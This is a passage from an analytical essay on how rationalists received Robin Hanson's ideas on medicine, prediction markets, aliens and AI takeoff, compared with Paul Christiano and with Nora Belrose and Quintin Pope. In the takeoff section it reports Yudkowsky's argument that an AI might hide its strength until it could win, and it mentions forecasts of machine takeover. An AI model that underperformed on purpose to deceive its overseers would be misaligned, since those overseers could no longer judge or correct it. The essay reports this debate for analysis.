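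Other people also took Hanson's views on medicine seriously. In *How Contrarian is the Hansonian View of Medicine?*, Caplan recalled that he first took Hanson for "a brilliant lone nut" on the subject, but came to agree with him after questioning every health expert he met and deciding that Hanson's view of the evidence was mainstream. He quoted the Harvard health economist David Cutler, who counted 25 percent of care as unnecessary and 10 percent of spending as administrative waste, and thought better information and fewer errors might bring the total near half. "The potential savings are as high as Hanson guesses", Cutler wrote. Hanson's more contrarian claim was that almost any way of cutting that much would help, whereas Cutler was talking about waste that experts can find, including paperwork.

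### From one dispute to contrarians in general

Alexander's attack changed at least one reader's mind about contrarians as well as medicine. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a post on LessWrong, reports that its author gave Hanson's view of medicine significant credence until reading Alexander, and would now bet against it at upwards of 9 to 1. The author had similarly changed their mind about books and blogs arguing that sleep is overrated, that education teaches little, that mental illness is mostly a matter of unusual preferences, and that Covid escaped from a laboratory. In each case the contrarian's argument seemed to fail under scrutiny. The post's explanation is that attacks on conventional wisdom are more fun to read than dull literature reviews, so people who get their ideas from blogs hear far more from the contrarian side.

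This writer comes close to admitting a reputation discount in print and names Hanson as one of the examples, but AI isn't one of the subjects. The first contrarian on the list is Yudkowsky, for saying that dieting doesn't really work. Anyone who applied the lesson consistently would also have to discount Yudkowsky's forecast of a machine takeover.

The writer had also changed position after hearing only one side. One commenter was fairly confident that Alexander had misrepresented Hanson and advised waiting for a reply, but added that Hanson states his views on medicine in a confusing way "that reliably leads to misinterpretation". Another pointed out that the 9 to 1 bet might lose if Hanson's real claim was milder.

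A third commenter pointed out that when someone argues well for an unpopular idea that is correct, other people come to accept it and it stops being contrarian. If Hanson proposed ten odd ideas and persuaded people of four, those four would come to look like common sense, and the other six would make him look like a man who is always wrong. By this reasoning, a contrarian's reputation understates his record, and the more persuasive he has been, the more it does so.

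Another reader, who described a gentler discount, tends to presume that prominent contrarians are "exaggerating for effect", and then often agrees that common opinion should move somewhat in their direction. Someone who read Hanson this way could admire and learn from him without ever accepting a conclusion at full strength. This would have worked quite well on medicine, where his casual remarks went further than his considered position, but it would go wrong on AI, because he gives his low probabilities of disaster as literal estimates.

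### His ideas that caught on

A LessWrong poster once described almost exactly such a reputation discount, writing that whenever Hanson says anything, "a big opposition magically appears", full of people who might have been in favour if someone else had said it. Another reader doubted this, having met several fans of Hanson's ideas and nobody who said they disliked them. This reader thought ideas spread when they are catchy or profitable, or when someone promotes them energetically, which Hanson mostly hadn't done. The poster then gave examples: the post on redistributing sex, the medicine dispute, Cowen's criticism of a property tax that Hanson favours, and some brutal replies on Twitter. None of these examples was about AI, and the poster wondered whether they might even be signs of success.

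Prediction markets are his clearest success. According to George Mason University, Hanson was the first to write in detail about creating and subsidizing markets to get better estimates on important topics. After the early market at Xanadu, he was a principal architect of the Foresight Exchange, a public website opened in 1994, and of two forecasting markets for American intelligence agencies between 2010 and 2015. Rationalists took up prediction markets even though they had caused his first scandal, over betting on terrorism. One LessWrong reader used market prices during the nuclear scare over Ukraine to decide when an evacuation plan should start. Effective altruists also use his analysis of why such markets struggle. In the discussion around *Forecasting newsletter looking back at 2021* on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone cited his view that the hardest part is finding a customer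 willing to pay for the information.

But they adopted less than he proposed. Hanson's larger plan, which he calls futarchy, is a form of government that would use prediction markets to choose its policies. That goes far beyond a website where hobbyists bet on elections.

Alexander borrowed other ideas from Hanson. During the medicine dispute, he wrote that he had "a huge amount of respect" for Hanson, who had developed or popularized many of the ideas that still shaped Alexander's thinking. He then used one of them against Hanson. Psychologists distinguish between "near" thinking, which is concrete and practical, and "far" thinking, which is abstract and idealistic, and Hanson had popularized the distinction among bloggers. To make the question concrete, Alexander described his baby son, whose head was misshapen and for whom specialists recommended a $300 helmet, and asked Hanson whether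 to buy it. He has also written about Hanson's advice to "pull the rope sideways", which means staying out of the political tug-of-war and pushing for changes that neither side is resisting.

In the 1990s Hanson inferred from the empty-looking sky that something, which he called the Great Filter, keeps life from spreading through space. Bostrom built a 2008 essay on this idea. He hoped Mars would prove lifeless, because if life begins easily, the obstacle is more likely to lie ahead of humanity. Hanson complained that Bostrom neglected his objection to foom six years later in *Superintelligence*. If so, it wasn't because Bostrom ignored Hanson on principle.

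The Great Filter came before the scandals, but the theory of grabby aliens came after all of them, in 2021. The later theory brought Hanson a run of interviews, although they show public attention more than adoption by rationalists. A reader of Hanson's blog called the theory a reasonable analysis of the situation and said Hanson's gift was for new ideas that fit what people already know, not for contradicting them.

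That reader's distinction fits most of these cases. Rationalists took ideas from Hanson when the ideas added to what they believed, and resisted when he told them that something they were sure of was wrong, as he did on medicine and AI risk. But the two groups of ideas differ in other ways. People can check a prediction market against the outcome, so they don't need to trust its inventor. His theory of distant aliens can't be checked, but accepting it doesn't require anyone to change careers. His claims about AI are hard to verify and would require more of the people who accepted them, so his reputation could matter more there. His success with prediction markets therefore shows that people didn't discount everything he said, but they could still have discounted his views on AI to a smaller degree.

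### Christiano and gradual progress

Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky contra Christiano on AI takeoff speeds*, described what had become of Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, eleven weeks before Hanson complained in June 2022 that nobody engaged him any more. He compared the debate's standing among people who look forward to transforming humanity with that of the Scopes trial, but wrote that Hanson's ideas "seem a bit weird now" and had seemed a bit weird in 2008 as well. Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and his position became less relevant because machine learning advanced much faster than uploading. The "gradualist torch" had passed to Paul Christiano, whose 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones.

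Alexander gave the dated scenario as his reason and mentioned neither scandal nor contrarianism. That reason is only partly fair, because Hanson's case that progress comes in many small steps doesn't depend on what the first AIs are made of, and he had been developing it for ordinary software since 2016. Alexander seems to have judged that argument by Hanson's stranger ideas about ems. If so, Hanson's reputation for odd ideas, earned through *The Age of Em*, hurt him on a question where ems hardly matter, even though his posts about sex had nothing to do with it.

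Christiano also gave people a different claim to argue with, a prediction about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects a complete four-year period in which it doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. His main reason is that anyone who can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would still have been useful. So weaker AI should transform the economy before the strongest AI arrives, which would give people time to test systems and prepare governments.

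Yudkowsky replied, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that a curve can be smooth in hindsight and still take people by surprise. Alexander illustrated this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything changes. Yudkowsky added that regulators might keep mildly impressive systems off the market, and that an AI might pretend to be weaker than it was until it could win. Hanson's critics raised the objection about pretending against him in 2023. Christiano and Hanson, both gradualists, therefore met some of the same resistance, which is what one would expect if critics were judging the argument.

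Christiano, however, explained better than Hanson why AI wouldn't repeat humans' sudden lead over other apes. Hanson had attributed that lead to culture, which leaves open whether some small improvement might produce a similar leap in an AI. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a large and easy gain was left unused. Alexander compared this to a company that forgets to set up a sales department, then goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions once it has one. AI companies are looking for every useful skill they can sell, so they shouldn't leave such gains unused. Alexander said that Christiano had convinced him not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. A reader could prefer Christiano's explanation without knowing who had written either one.

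Christiano's views were also much closer than Hanson's to those of the people he was arguing with. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, so Alexander called him a gradualist only in relative terms. Nor did he follow Hanson in advising people to wait. He thought gradual progress made it less necessary to solve every technical problem in advance and more important to help governments and companies steer, so safety researchers could agree with him and still have useful work to do.

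Even so, Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018 and waited more than three and a half years for Yudkowsky to address it in detail. In a LessWrong thread titled *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, participants quoted a statement on behalf of Yudkowsky and his colleagues that their silence didn't mean they agreed. They cited "opportunity costs" and the number of separate pieces in their own view. Yudkowsky went through the post on September 14, 2021, after the researcher Richard Ngo asked him to, and he and Christiano then debated it directly. Hanson had gone about two and a half years without a substantial reply when he complained. If a respected insider with no scandals waited longer than that for the same opponent, Hanson's reputation isn't needed to explain why he had to wait.

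### Belrose and Pope

Christiano shared Hanson's expectation of gradual progress but was far more worried. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, are closer to Hanson in how little they worry. They argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, and training acts on the whole network, whereas parents and governments can influence people only from the outside. Safety researchers who disagreed, including Steven Byrnes, answered them at length.

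On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone presented a response by Hanson as a knock-down argument against AI risk. A commenter objected that Hanson addressed only foom, and did so "heuristically, not from any technical arguments", and that experts such as Belrose and Pope were offering more credible counterarguments. The commenter said they would probably count as a skeptic about AI risk by the movement's standards, so the objection came from someone who was partly on Hanson's side but thought he was the wrong person to cite.

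The complaint that Hanson deals only with foom is too strong for his work as a whole, since he had also written about AI managers, coups and rival systems. The complaint about heuristics is accurate, since he argues from economics and the history of other technologies and says little about training. Some readers will think history is the better guide when nobody understands the machines well. But after ChatGPT, many people were asking whether developers could make a particular kind of system behave, and Belrose and Pope addressed that question.

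The commenter also noted that Belrose and Pope put the risk well above zero, and thought that they, like Christiano, were somewhat closer to the consensus than Hanson was.

### The comparisons side by side

| Case | Reception | What differed besides reputation | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson on medicine | No answer from Alexander for fifteen years, then near agreement | Hanson's confusing wording; Alexander's medical training | The idea that only changes in AI could leave Hanson unanswered |
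| Hanson on prediction markets | Wide use, short of futarchy | Anyone can check the results | A blanket discount on Hanson |
| Hanson on aliens | Bostrom built on the Great Filter; many interviews on grabby aliens | Little depends on the answer | A blanket discount on Hanson |
| Christiano on gradual progress | Alexander named him the leading gradualist; Yudkowsky replied after three and a half years | No ems; a sharper argument; more worry about AI | Reputation as the reason for slow replies |
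| Belrose and Pope on low risk | Long replies; one skeptic rated them above Hanson | Technical detail about current systems | The idea that rationalists won't hear any optimist |

Of the four rival explanations, these comparisons most weaken the one based on the field's growth. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff publicly and at length in 2021, so growth hadn't crowded out the topic or Yudkowsky. The comparisons most support the explanation that Hanson's scenario looked dated, because Alexander gave that as his reason. The preference for Belrose and Pope fits both of the others, that critics found Hanson's arguments wrong and that he had fallen behind the newer work. It is hard to say which it fits better, because a critic who wants arguments about neural networks may want a better argument or an author who knows the newer work better.

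Both comparisons are seriously confounded. Christiano, Belrose and Pope differed from Hanson in both reputation and argument, and both differences favoured them, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to their better reception. Christiano was also an insider in AI safety whose colleagues were bound to run into his work, while Hanson published mostly on his own blog. In the other comparison, rationalists followed Hanson on subjects where they had little to lose by doing so.

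This account also relies too much on Alexander's opinions. He put off answering Hanson on medicine, called Hanson's AI views weird and named Christiano as successor, but one reader's habits may not be the community's. His case does at least show how the same reader treated Hanson on different subjects. Alexander borrowed Hanson's ideas about near and far thinking, left his claims about medicine unanswered for fifteen years, and set aside his view of AI for a reason that applied to only part of it.

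A cleaner test would be to give rationalists the same essay on AI risk, attributed to Hanson for half of them and to an unknown economist for the other half, and ask how convincing they found it. Barnes and colleagues ran a similar experiment about foot powder, using invented scientists. It would be harder with Hanson because many readers would recognise his style.
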